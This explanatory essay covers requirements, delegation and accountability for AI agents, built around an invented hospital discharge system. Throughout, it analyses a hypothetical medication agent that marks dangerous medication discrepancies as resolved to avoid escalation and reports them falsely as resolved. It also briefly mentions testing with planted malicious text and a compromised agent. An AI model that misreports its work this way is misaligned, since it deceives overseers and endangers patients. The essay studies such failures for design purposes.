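If the record justifies an AI agent, the team writes an *Agentic Delegation Policy*, which has six parts. For the discharge system, it includes the following:

| Part | What it settles | Example from the discharge system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, what counts as success, and when to stop | Stop if chart data are still missing after two hours, or if a clinician overrides the system |
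| Authority | Which actions the agent may take, and with how much oversight | The three tiers described below |
| Information and memory | Which sources to trust, and what to keep for how long | Delete the patient's details when the episode closes; keep only anonymised patterns |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Escalate unresolved conflicts to a clinician after a set number of attempts |
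| Assurance | Logs, monitors and tests | Log every access to data; test with malicious text planted in discharge notes |
| Evolution | What to recheck after a change | After a model upgrade, test the tiers and escalation again and get clinical sign-off |

Stop conditions are easy to overlook. Arora and colleagues call "keep trying" a requirements decision in itself, and blame runaway behaviour on leaving that decision out.

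The authority part sorts actions into tiers. In the *autonomous* tier, the agent acts without review, as when it reads a chart or compares medication lists. In the *advisory* tier, it may only make proposals, such as draft discharge instructions, which a person must approve. The *prohibited* tier covers actions the agent may never take, whatever its instructions, such as changing a standing medication order.

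None of these tiers includes marking a discrepancy as resolved, the action that caused the harm in the invented failure. The success condition requires every discrepancy to be "resolved or escalated", but the policy has no rule about who may resolve one. The prohibited tier covers actions outside the delegated domain, but resolving discrepancies is well within that domain. The omission is easy to make because a status field looks like bookkeeping. A team could find such gaps by listing every field the software can write to and putting each one in a tier.

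Putting the action in the advisory tier would be safest, but a pharmacist would then have to confirm every closure. The hospital could instead put it in the autonomous tier for differences that cannot affect the dose, such as a brand name in one record and the generic name in the other.

Arora and colleagues developed both documents in consultation with two senior practitioners, one from enterprise AI and one from healthcare. The only other support for the documents is the two worked examples. Nobody has yet shown that teams who write such policies build safer systems, or that two teams would sort the same actions into the same tiers. There is stronger evidence that something of the kind is needed. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed AI agents, 25 of which had no published internal safety evaluation. Of the 355 papers on building AI agents in the main collection of *Software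 Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, 215 address testing and only 26 address requirements.

### Authority down the chain, accountability up

The policy treats the discharge system as one unit, but the hospital passes the work to the orchestrator, which passes it to the medication agent. Such chains will probably get longer as AI agents hire each other's services. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sets out how authority could move down such a chain while accountability moves up.

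Each time an AI agent delegates part of its task, it should pass on only the permissions that part needs. If the orchestrator can read charts, write statuses and contact insurers, the medication agent should get only the first two permissions. An attacker who takes over the medication agent then cannot reach the insurers. In high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person approves it. They would also withdraw access along the whole chain if an agent starts to behave suspiciously. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a system checks each action against both the AI agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment.

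Suppose *A* delegates a task to *B*, and *B* delegates part of it to *C*. *A* often cannot watch *C* directly, so *B* checks *C*'s work and sends *A* a signed report. *A* then has to judge whether *B* is good at checking. *B* is responsible to *A* for the whole task, including *C*'s part, although *B* may seek compensation from *C* under their own agreement.

In a very long chain of delegation, the person at the top can't be expected to audit everyone below. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points where an AI agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. However, an AI agent has no money of its own, so it can take on liability only if a company backs it financially. The same applies to their proposal that agents deposit a financial stake before starting work.

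A signature shows who made a report and that nobody has altered it, but not that the report is true. The medication agent could sign "discrepancy resolved" when it isn't, and the orchestrator could pass that on with its own signature. Tomašev and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing a task to be delegated only if the delegator can verify the result. If it can't, it should split the task until it can. The orchestrator can verify that two lists give the same dose, but however far it splits the task, it cannot verify that a difference is harmless unless somebody supplies a rule or a person makes the judgment.

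Human overseers who receive too many requests stop reading them, which Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", where an organisation puts someone with no real control over the outcome in the chain to take the blame. They propose letting routine work through and requiring more of the overseer, such as a written justification, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. This depends on software being able to identify uncertain cases, but the medication agent had learned to treat small discrepancies as routine.

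### Leaving the plan to a program

Another way to limit a language model is to take planning away from it. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, in *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems*, do this with i+, an extension of iStar 2.0 that also records what must be true before a task starts, what triggers it, and what it changes. This is enough detail to translate an i+ model into a program in IndiGolog, a language based on formal logic. Goals become procedures and tasks become actions. An AND-refinement becomes a sequence of steps, and an OR-refinement becomes a choice made as the program runs.

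Their example is a meeting scheduler with three software actors:

1. The *meeting organiser*, an ordinary logical program, decides whether to collect people's constraints by email or through an online poll.
2. The *communication agent*, which uses a language model, reads each emailed reply and returns three lists: times when the person is available, times they prefer, and times they could manage if need be.
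3. The *scheduling agent*, for example a constraint solver, picks the time.

With the program in charge, the IndiGolog interpreter can search the possible executions for one in which the system looks for a meeting time before it has heard from everyone important. If it finds one, the designers can fix the flaw before anyone misses a meeting. Banihashemi and colleagues accept that a modern language model could perhaps do the whole job, which would be a simpler design, but nobody could then be sure why it chose a time or whether it had ignored an important participant.

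The drawback is that the system can use only the strategies in the diagram. A human assistant whose emails go unanswered might phone, ask a colleague, or notice that the person is on leave, but the organiser has only email and the poll. The email procedure published by Banihashemi and colleagues waits until every participant has responded, so one person who doesn't reply could hold up the meeting unless the designers add a time limit. This hardly matters for a meeting scheduler. But the method requires designers to list the steps beforehand, and Arora and colleagues used an AI agent on the ward because nobody could list them.

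Checking the output also has a limit, because it can miss a misreading of what a participant wrote. Suppose a participant writes, "Tuesday is fine, but only after three", and the language model lists all of Tuesday as available. The list has the right format and is consistent with the program's other data, so it passes the check, and the solver may choose Tuesday at ten. Banihashemi and colleagues leave open how accurate language models are at this step and whether users should check the result, and they report no evaluation of the scheduler.

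On the ward, the method would still have prevented the medication agent's habit, because a fixed rule would decide whether to escalate. The language model would only extract the drug and dose from each record, so its errors would be misreadings, which a pharmacist can find by comparing the extract with the record.

### Does friction measure harm?

Designers could also let an AI agent act freely until a warning signal crosses a threshold. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, set such thresholds at design time, using a risk index built from signs that the user is resisting:

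index = *P* × *S* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

*P* grows with the number of recent prompts from the software. *S* combines slow responses, refusals and abandoned tasks. *T* estimates the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the index rises. By default, the software switches to a more cautious mode when the index reaches 0.6, and a person takes over at a higher, critical threshold. In the paper's example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected five. The index is about 0.27 after two unanswered prompts and about 0.56 after five, just below the 0.6 threshold.

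Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations with different random seeds. Silent failures occurred in none of the runs with the full method and in 96% of the runs that relied on sensors alone. But the traces were synthetic, and the simulation defined failure through the same trust estimate that goes into the index. Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the false alarms, which they counted against the index's own threshold rather than against what was actually safe. No one has yet validated the index with people.

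Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the index to recorded traces from seven language models that had received harmful requests. The refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9% for one model and from 95.5% to 100% for another. For the other five, it changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Even the two gains are weak evidence about friction, because this test replaced the response delay with a severity score for each type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. The index therefore already included a judgment of how harmful the request was.

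The index is better suited to detecting annoyed or disengaged users than dangerous software. Friction can accompany harm, since a resident who stops answering reminders may have fallen. But the medication agent caused harm by avoiding friction, because marking a discrepancy as resolved leads to no prompt, delay or refusal. With no prompts and staff responding at normal speed, the index would be 0.1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.05, well inside the zone for routine autonomy. If the agent behaved well and escalated more, busy pharmacists would take longer to respond and the index would rise. Tomašev and colleagues recommend adding some friction on purpose, so that overseers stop and think.

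### Can anyone set the limits in advance?

All these proposals assume that somebody can say beforehand how free a machine should be. Arora and colleagues argue that if no one decides this in the requirements, a developer will decide it while writing a prompt or configuring a tool, where clinicians and patients will never see the decision. Writing the limit down also lets testers check whether the machine stays within it.

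The case against fixing an agent's freedom in advance comes from people who build these systems. Cannavale and colleagues found that teams discover requirements by building an AI agent and watching it, and their last 11 interviews added nothing new to this finding. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes another study, in which 17 experienced developers kept adjusting the actions they prohibited and found it hard to decide how explicitly to state goals. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the study of human organisations, where no single structure is best for every task, and conclude that an agent's level of autonomy "should not be static".

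Secure Tropos helps here, because the two sides are partly talking about different things. A team can limit what an actor may do *at most* without foreseeing its behaviour, provided that the team lists the permitted actions and forbids everything else. Nobody foresaw the log-analysis agent's scanning scripts, for example, but permission to contact only the company's own servers would have made them harmless. Such a list also blocks useful actions that nobody thought of, but the team can add those later, whereas it may not be able to undo a harmful one.

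The minimum an actor must do is much harder to settle in advance, because it depends on cases nobody has seen yet and on what people value. The same survey describes an experiment by Hagar and Diakopoulos, who set up an AI agent for a journalism task in two ways. One version, designed to produce defensible work, asked for approval whenever a decision was ambiguous. The other, designed for efficiency, carried on with fewer interruptions. The comparison covered only three runs of one task, but a newsroom could reasonably want either version, so analysing the task alone could not have shown which was right.

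So the hospital should fix the medication agent's permissions before the agent starts work, and expect to revise its standard for a safely resolved discrepancy. The agent could begin in the advisory tier, where a pharmacist confirms each closure. If the pharmacist checks 300 closures and finds no dangerous mistakes, the true rate of dangerous mistakes is probably below 1%, and the hospital can decide whether that is low enough to let the agent close such cases alone. The result would apply only to similar cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and 300 closures from familiar wards would be weak evidence about its performance on a new one. The hospital should restart the count after a model upgrade, because the old model made the earlier closures.

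Somebody also has to decide whether 1% is low enough. The pharmacists who would save time, the managers who want shorter delays and the patients who bear the risk may well disagree. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* lists whose request should take priority in such conflicts as an open research question.

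## When a goal is missed, who is responsible for what?

The discharge system will sometimes send a patient home on the wrong medicines, whatever limits the hospital sets. A goal model of the ward shows that the hospital relied on the medication agent to reconcile the records and on the clinician to check the draft, but not who has to explain an error to the patient or whether the hospital can demand an explanation from the software supplier.

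In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh argue that the dependency link leaves out accountability. An analyst using Tropos can write that a patient depends on a physician for an examination, but people can depend on someone who never agreed to help them. The patient can demand an explanation only if they can legitimately expect the physician to do the examination, and Chopra and Singh argue that this expectation justifies the dependency. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) observe that established requirements methods can trace who performed an action but do not help one party call another to account.

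### Doing the work and answering for it

*Responsibility modelling as a technique for organisational requirements definition* (Strens and Dobson, 1994) represents an organisation as a network of responsibilities and applies the idea to computer workstations for hospital clinicians. Each responsibility brings obligations, the things its holder must do. An earlier paper of the same title (Dobson and Strens, 1993) divides these into obligations that people must carry out themselves and obligations that they can transfer to a computer. The transferable ones become requirements on the software. On a ward, for example, clinicians can transfer the task of comparing two medication lists, but they must apologise to a patient themselves.

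Sommerville's *Models for Responsibility Assignment* adds a distinction between consequential and causal responsibility. *Consequential responsibility* determines who gets the blame or credit for an outcome, and only a person, a role or an organisation can hold it. *Causal responsibility* is the duty to make something happen or prevent it, and software can hold it too. Despite its name, Sommerville's causal responsibility is a form of assigned responsibility, because someone sets it beforehand. For example, a janitor may have causal responsibility for checking every two hours that the doors are locked, while the security officer has consequential responsibility for the building's security.

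An actor can hold consequential responsibility without deserving blame. If the janitor follows the procedure and a burglar still gets in, the fault may lie with whoever designed the procedure. Someone must have the authority to decide who is at fault, and needs evidence such as logs or damage reports. Delegating work does not normally transfer the consequential responsibility for it, so a hospital that delegates medication checks to software is still responsible for them.

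Sommerville lists six faults that an analyst can look for. The examples from the ward are invented:

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has the duty, often because designers considered only the normal case | Nobody rechecks discrepancies marked as resolved |
| Duplicated | Several holders act on the same duty, perhaps in different ways | A doctor and a pharmacist both correct the medication list |
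| Uncommunicated | The person in a role doesn't know about the duty | A new clinician thinks the signature covers only the discharge date |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources | The clinician must check the medicines without seeing the original records |
| Overloaded | The holder has too many duties to do them all properly | One pharmacist reviews escalations from every ward |
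| Fragile | Nobody can take over from an absent holder | The only pharmacist on duty falls ill |

People can also know about a duty but misunderstand its extent. *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems* (Sommerville, Lock and Storer, 2012) gives the example of a university lecturer who has to arrange seminars. One person may take this to mean finding speakers, while another expects the lecturer to book the room and order refreshments as well.

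Sommerville and colleagues recommend asking people about their responsibilities instead of their goals, because they think people can discuss responsibilities much more easily. People find their goals hard to put into words, many organisations have no coherent set of goals, and an employee's real goal may be promotion. In an earlier chapter, however, Sommerville warns that people may also find their responsibilities difficult to describe, or forget some of them. Sommerville recommends watching people at work, although few projects have time for this.

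### The beds that were not in the database

Sommerville's main case comes from a hospital where researchers had done this. A bed manager had consequential responsibility for getting each incoming patient a bed. An admissions secretary allocated the beds using a database, which nurses were supposed to update whenever a patient left.

The database was rarely accurate. This hardly mattered while several beds were free, because the secretary needed only one. When the database showed no free beds, the bed manager ignored it and phoned the wards or walked round the hospital to find one.

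Some updates were late because nurses were busy with patients, but they delayed others on purpose. The hospital often postponed planned operations, such as knee replacements, to make room for new arrivals. Nurses knew how much a cancellation would distress these patients, some of whom they had cared for before, so they kept an empty bed out of the database until the expected patient arrived. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew about this and discussed each hidden bed with the ward before releasing it.

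The responsibility model helps explain why management could not simply order the nurses to stop. The directorate manager had authority over bed allocation, and the admissions secretary worked in the same branch of the organisation, but the nurses worked in another branch, under the nursing director. Even the hospital's administrators recognised that letting clinical judgement prevail was often the best compromise. But Sommerville gives no figures for how long other patients waited while beds stood empty, so the case doesn't show that the nurses' choices were best for patients overall.

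### What a responsible person needs to know

Someone with a duty needs the means to carry it out. Sommerville and colleagues distinguish physical resources, such as ambulances, which can run out, from information, which many people can use at once. They ask each duty holder what information the duty requires, where it comes from and how it arrives. They also ask what the holder records, and what would happen if the information were missing, wrong, incomplete, late or early.

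They applied these questions to the evacuation of an area threatened by flooding, using material from a 2005 flood in north-west England. The police coordinated the evacuation, the fire service handled rescues, and two levels of local government arranged transport and shelter. Drawing the model revealed that the emergency plan made nobody responsible for collecting information about the evacuees. The questions about information led to specific requirements. For example, rescuers need a list of schools and care homes whose occupants cannot leave unaided, but the district council keeps that list and may be closed at night. The coordination system therefore has to store its own copy, which is useful even if it is out of date.

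On the ward, asking the same questions before anyone was harmed would have shown that the clinician needs both the health record and the pharmacy record to check the medicines but receives only a summary.

Sommerville and colleagues have used the method on 300-page emergency plans, but they do not claim that it leads to better requirements than other methods. It also works less well when applied after the event. *Modelling in Practice* describes an attempt to model a failed project at the London Ambulance Service, but the published material contained too little detail to establish who had held which responsibilities.

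### Commitments

Responsibility models describe duties in ordinary language, which leaves room for argument about whether the holder fulfilled them. Research on systems of interacting software offers a stricter form, the *social commitment*. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, describes it as a relation between a *debtor*, who owes something, and a *creditor*, to whom the debtor owes it. It also has a condition and a promised result:

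C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

For example, C(buyer, seller, goods, pay) means that the buyer is committed to the seller to pay if the goods arrive. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, a set of lecture slides, traces how such a commitment can develop:

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The buyer makes the promise | Active and conditional |
| The goods arrive | *Detached*: the buyer now owes payment unconditionally |
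| The buyer pays | Satisfied, or *discharged* |
| The goods arrive but the buyer never pays | Violated |
| The goods never arrive and the buyer never pays | Expired |

The parties can also change a commitment. Singh (1999) identified the main operations in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*. A debtor can cancel a commitment or delegate it to a new debtor, and a creditor can release the debtor or assign the commitment to a new creditor.

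The table does not refer to what the buyer wants or believes. A buyer who never intended to pay has the same commitment as an honest one, and anyone who can observe the delivery and the payment can tell whether the buyer kept it. Under Singh's test of compliance, no interaction should end with a participant having a detached commitment it has not discharged.

This is useful for learning actors, whose preferences are hard to discover. One goal from the earlier repair on the ward was that the medication agent should escalate every flagged discrepancy within five minutes. Chopra and Singh allow only people and organisations to owe commitments, so the supplier would be the debtor:

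C(supplier, hospital, flagged, escalated within 5 minutes)

The hospital needs only a log and a clock to establish that the supplier broke the commitment, whereas predicting whether the software will escalate would require estimating how much weight the software gives to speed. The commitment needs a time limit, because without one the supplier could always reply that the escalation was still to come.

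The approach works only if both sides can observe the condition and the result. A commitment to "escalate every dangerous discrepancy" would again leave them arguing about what was dangerous. The examples so far are *practical* commitments, in which the debtor promises to bring something about. The contract could also include a *dialectical* commitment, in which the debtor vouches that something is true. The supplier could vouch to the hospital that whenever the status is "resolved", the discrepancy really has been resolved, which is the assumption that failed in the original example. If a pharmacist's recheck found otherwise, the supplier would have to account for the false claim, whatever the software had learned.

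### Commitments between hospital departments

Chopra and Singh apply commitments to Abraham and Reddy's earlier study of patient transfers from the emergency department to a neuroscience ward in a 501-bed hospital. Patients sometimes arrived with incomplete lab work. The ward's staff also complained that patients weren't well kept, but the emergency department's charge nurse did not consider this the department's responsibility. In Chopra and Singh's redesign, the emergency department commits to the patient that it will complete the lab work. Because overwork can be a legitimate excuse, the hospital also gives each employee the *power* to decline work beyond their capacity.

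Abraham and Reddy also found wards that failed to report free beds, in one case because nurses wanted to avoid an hour of cumbersome work just before a shift change. In response, Chopra and Singh have the ward commit to the hospital to update the information as soon as a bed is free. The nurses in Sommerville's case would often have broken that commitment, for a much better reason. Chopra and Singh let autonomous parties break commitments as long as they answer for it. A nurse could explain that the bed was for a patient who had waited months for a new knee, and the hospital could accept the explanation.

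This would make an informal practice visible, so people could discuss whether it was fair to other patients. It might also end the practice, if nurses expected a reprimand and released the beds to avoid one. Nobody has implemented the redesign, so nobody knows which would happen. Chopra and Singh say that commitments clarify expectations but do not guarantee that anyone will meet them.

### Could an AI agent give its own account?

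Chopra and Singh would have the supplier explain what its software did. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what the software would need in order to take part in the explanation itself. While it works, an AI agent would have to keep a *trace* containing the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its choice and reasons, and the result. After a failure, the process would have three phases:

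1. *Information.* The AI agent gives an account of what it did.
2. *Debate.* The person or program that requested the account asks why the agent acted as it did, and what it would have done in other circumstances.
3. *Judgement.* The questioner decides whether the conduct was acceptable and chooses a remedy, such as correcting the error, compensating the victim, imposing a sanction or changing the rules.

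An outcome that falls short of the best possible one doesn't justify an inquiry. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no complaint. If the trip takes 31 minutes, the passenger does have one, but may decide it isn't worth pursuing unless they missed a flight.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an invented earthquake response. A delivery robot arrives hours late because it met an obstacle that was not on its map, and injured people get worse. The human operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight. The robot answers that its rules allowed one only if the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later several drones stop working for lack of maintenance, and the operator has to explain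 that decision to a supervisor.

In this story the robot's account is useful because its mistake came from an explicit rule, which it could quote and the operator could change. The medication agent's habit came from training. It might report that it closed the discrepancy because small discrepancies are harmless, which would accurately describe what it had learned but be medically wrong. If a language model wrote the account, it might also make up a reason. Cranefield and Oren list judging whether an account is sound as one of the tasks for a future testbed. They have not built and tested such a system, and it is also unclear how much a trace should contain and how to summarise it for a busy person.

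### Boundaries that a program enforces

Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, have a working system, with a narrower purpose. In their programming language, Touba, the programmer gives each AI agent a responsibility with three parts:

- The *mandate* states the task in ordinary language, such as "Register the supplied invoice ID."
- The *executable contracts* determine which tools the AI agent may use, who may call it, which data it may reach and when a person must approve.
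- *Attribution* connects each action or refusal in the log to the AI agent and the contracts concerned.

The software enforces only the contracts. In the theoretical model behind the language, a tool call may start only if

all eight checks pass ∧ (no approval needed ∨ approval given) ∧ the run is active ∧ calls used < limit

The eight checks cover, among other things, the caller's identity and the acting AI agent's permissions. If any check fails, the call does not start.

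Lo and colleagues tested this with an invoice program in which one AI agent coordinates and another, the clerk, is allowed to write to a register. They scripted the decisions to force particular mistakes. When the coordinator tried to write to the register directly, the software blocked it and the register stayed empty. The software also blocked the write when a person had approved the work but the tool lacked permission. In another test, a limit of one tool call stopped a second entry and left the first in place. With the right permissions or a higher limit, the same actions went through.

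They also ran seven synthetic business tasks with seven language models and five methods, two of them in Touba, repeating each combination five times. Of the 1,225 runs, 67 failed. In 36, the AI agents used up their allowed operations, and in 31 they produced a wrong result. The Touba versions produced 24 of the wrong results, and the software had not refused any action in those runs. In five cases, a simulated approver had approved a purchase before the AI agent placed the order, but the recorded values did not meet the business conditions.

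An AI agent can stay within its permissions, obtain approval and still do the wrong thing. The medication agent had permission to write "resolved", and Touba would have allowed it. The log would have recorded which AI agent wrote the status and under which contract, which would help an inquiry, but it would not have recorded that the discrepancy was dangerous.

Approval has another weakness in Touba. The theoretical model ties each approval to one particular action, but in the language itself an approval resumes the paused program. Lo and colleagues say that real consent would also require a check on who gave it, a statement of what it covers, and a comparison with the action that follows. Without these, an inquiry may learn very little from a log entry marked "approved" about what the person agreed to.

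### Who was responsible for the discharge?

The hospital's inquiry can now consider several questions separately. In the table, we assume that the supplier must explain its training and tests to the hospital under its contract, and that the hospital must explain the whole discharge to the patient.

| Party | Assigned duty | Causal contribution | Duty to explain | Power to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
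| Medication agent | Resolve or escalate each discrepancy | Marked a dangerous one as resolved | None, but its log is evidence | None |
| Orchestrator | Pass unresolved conflicts to staff | Sent a summary that omitted the discrepancy | None, but its log is evidence | None |
| Supplier | Deliver software that meets the specification | Rewarded quick closure in training | To the hospital | Retrain the medication agent |
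| Hospital managers | Run a safe discharge process | Asked for shorter delays and arranged no rechecks | To the patient | Change the contract, the staffing and the agent's permissions |
| Clinician | Check the draft before signing | Signed it | To the hospital and the patient | Correct this patient's medicines and report the fault |
| Pharmacist | Check the medicines before dispensing them | Missed the error | To the hospital | Query a prescription and report the fault |

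Each column puts a different party at the centre. The medication agent made the first error in the patient's case, but it can neither answer for the error nor prevent the next one. The managers never touched the patient's record, yet they owe the patient the fullest explanation. Only the supplier can retrain the software. The clinician had the last clear duty to check before the patient left the ward, and has very little power to stop the same thing from happening again. (Ranking the contributions by size would need a formal measure.)

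If investigators ask only who was supposed to check the draft, they will look no further than the clinician whose name is on it. Suppose the clinician signs 20 drafts a day, and comparing the original records takes six minutes per patient. Checking them all would take two hours. If the hospital allows 30 minutes, the clinician can check five and has to sign the other 15 on trust. A more conscientious clinician would not have time to check them all either. In Sommerville's terms, the duty is both misassigned and overloaded.

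### Blame for the person who signs

Such a person is the *moral crumple zone* that Tomašev and colleagues warn about, a term from a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what the technology did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

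One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. The clinician was in a similar position, because the status "resolved" showed only that the software had closed the case. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Elish points out that automation gives pilots less practice at flying by hand and then returns control to them when flying is hardest.

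These few well-known accidents show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does. The operators and pilots also made mistakes, and bad design does not excuse every one of them. There is also a case for keeping the human duty strict. Cranefield and Oren cite research on how professional accountability protects the public from incompetent practitioners. A clinician who could never be blamed for signing a draft would have less reason to read it.

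Under Sommerville's rule about blame, which is a middle course, holders are at fault only if they didn't do everything that could reasonably be expected of them. A clinician who had time and both records but didn't look would be at fault. If the clinician had only 90 seconds and a summary, the fault would lie mainly with whoever designed the procedure. However, the rule depends on an honest record of who held which duty and with what means. Sommerville acknowledges that many organisations would rather conceal this information so that they can pass the blame on after a failure.

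Chopra and Singh's power to decline work would help before a failure, because the clinician could refuse to sign any draft they had no time to check. The hospital would be accountable for making sure that the clinician could refuse in practice. These refusals would delay 15 discharges a day, though the managers introduced the system to reduce delays. The managers could pay for another hour and a half of a clinician's time, or let the 15 patients leave with a note that nobody had compared their records.

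## Can each party's responsibility be calculated?

The inquiry into the discharge has a list of parties that contributed to the harm, but the list doesn't show how much each one contributed. Researchers have proposed several formulas for calculating this. Most measure causal responsibility and don't consider whether the party had a duty to behave differently.

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the party's act. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this *but-for test* as perhaps the most widely used in injury cases. Suppose the harm to a patient required three omissions: the medication agent did not escalate the discrepancy, and the clinician and the pharmacist each missed it. If any one of these had not occurred, the patient would not have been harmed, so all three pass the test.

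The but-for test fails when two causes were each enough to produce the outcome. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so neither passes the test. The same could happen on the ward. Suppose the discharge contained a dangerous dose that only the clinician could have corrected and a dangerous combination of drugs that only the pharmacist could have caught. Each let one error through, and either error alone would have injured the patient. Correcting just one would not have prevented the injury, so by the but-for test neither omission caused it.

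### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, an act is a cause if the outcome depends on it once we imagine some change in the other facts. Imagine that the pharmacist had caught the drug combination. The clinician's omission would then have decided whether the patient came to harm, so it counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern turn this into a *degree of responsibility*:

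degree = 1/(1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this party's act. A party whose act was not a cause has degree 0. When the harm needed all three omissions, no other change is necessary, so *k* = 0 and each party has degree 1. When either of two omissions would have sufficed, *k* = 1 and each party has degree 1/2. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one person's vote, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the result had been 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters would have had degree 1.

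The full definition restricts which imagined changes count, and the result depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's rock was also on target and would have broken the bottle a moment later. If the model records only who threw, Suzy and Billy both have degree 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has degree 1 and Billy has degree 0. But Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2 if the modeller rules out the possibility that Billy throws and misses.

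Designers can also use the degree of responsibility before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with degree 1 for a good outcome is critical, so a fault-tolerant system should not contain one. If the medication agent, the clinician and the pharmacist each caught an error independently, each would have degree 1/3 for the patient's safe discharge, and any two of them could fail without harm. On the ward, however, the clinician and pharmacist see only what the medication agent passes on, so the agent has degree 1.

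There is some evidence that the calculated degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*). Halpern mentions later research suggesting that people also consider how many ways an act could have become decisive, which the formula leaves out.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

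The degrees don't have to add up to one. In the case of the three omissions, they add up to three. That is reasonable for measuring how critical each party was, but it doesn't help an inquiry divide a bill for compensation.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, produces shares of responsibility. The calculation adds the parties' omissions one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one omission changes the outcome from safe to harmful, and a party's share is the fraction of orders in which its omission does this. If the harm requires all three omissions, the last one added always changes the outcome. Each party comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. If either of two omissions is enough, the first one added changes the outcome, and each party gets 1/2.

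The two measures can also disagree about who is most responsible. Suppose the patient faced two dangers, each enough to cause harm. One was a wrong dose that only the medication agent could have escalated. The other was a drug combination that the clinician and the pharmacist both missed, though either could have caught it.

| Case | Party | Degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needed all three omissions | Each of the three | 1 | 1/3 |
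| Either of two omissions was enough | Each of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The medication agent's omission was enough, and so were the clinician's and the pharmacist's together | Medication agent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| | Clinician | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| | Pharmacist | 1/2 | 1/6 |

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a case with this structure to show a limitation of the degree. Preventing the harm would have required the medication agent and one of the two people. The degree ignores the fact that the agent belongs to both of these pairs. However, the paper notes that degrees can be compared across models, while a Shapley share compares a party only with others in the same model. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians were more critical in this year's incidents than in last year's should therefore compare degrees.

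Neither measure reflects the size of a mistake in the everyday sense. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear only 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They feel that the person who dumped 900 pounds should bear more responsibility, and suggest weighting the variables to achieve this. But the collapse needed both loads, so their formula gives each person degree 1, with or without the weights (they say 1/2, which seems to be a slip). The Shapley value gives each person 1/2.

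### Blame depends on what a party believed

A party can cause harm without having reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define *blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the party believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

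Suppose the clinician put a probability of 0.1 on the state in which missing a discrepancy would cause harm, because the discrepancy was dangerous and the pharmacist would miss it as well. The clinician's degree is 1 in that state and 0 in all others, so the blame is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

This is the clinician's blame even if the harm then happens.

When someone causes harm through careless ignorance, the blame calculated depends on which beliefs are used. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and whose patient dies. The blame is 0 relative to what the doctor believed. But the danger is well documented, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. The formula can be used with either set of beliefs.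 Halpern suggests that the actual beliefs matter for judging intent, while the beliefs a person should have had may be more appropriate for liability.

It seems better to base blame on what a party could have found out with reasonable effort than on what it actually believed. Otherwise, a supplier that never tested its software on unfamiliar wards could sincerely believe it was safe there and get almost no blame. Suppose the hospital's managers put the risk at 0.01, but rechecking 300 closed discrepancies would have shown them that it was 0.1. Their blame should be based on 0.1.

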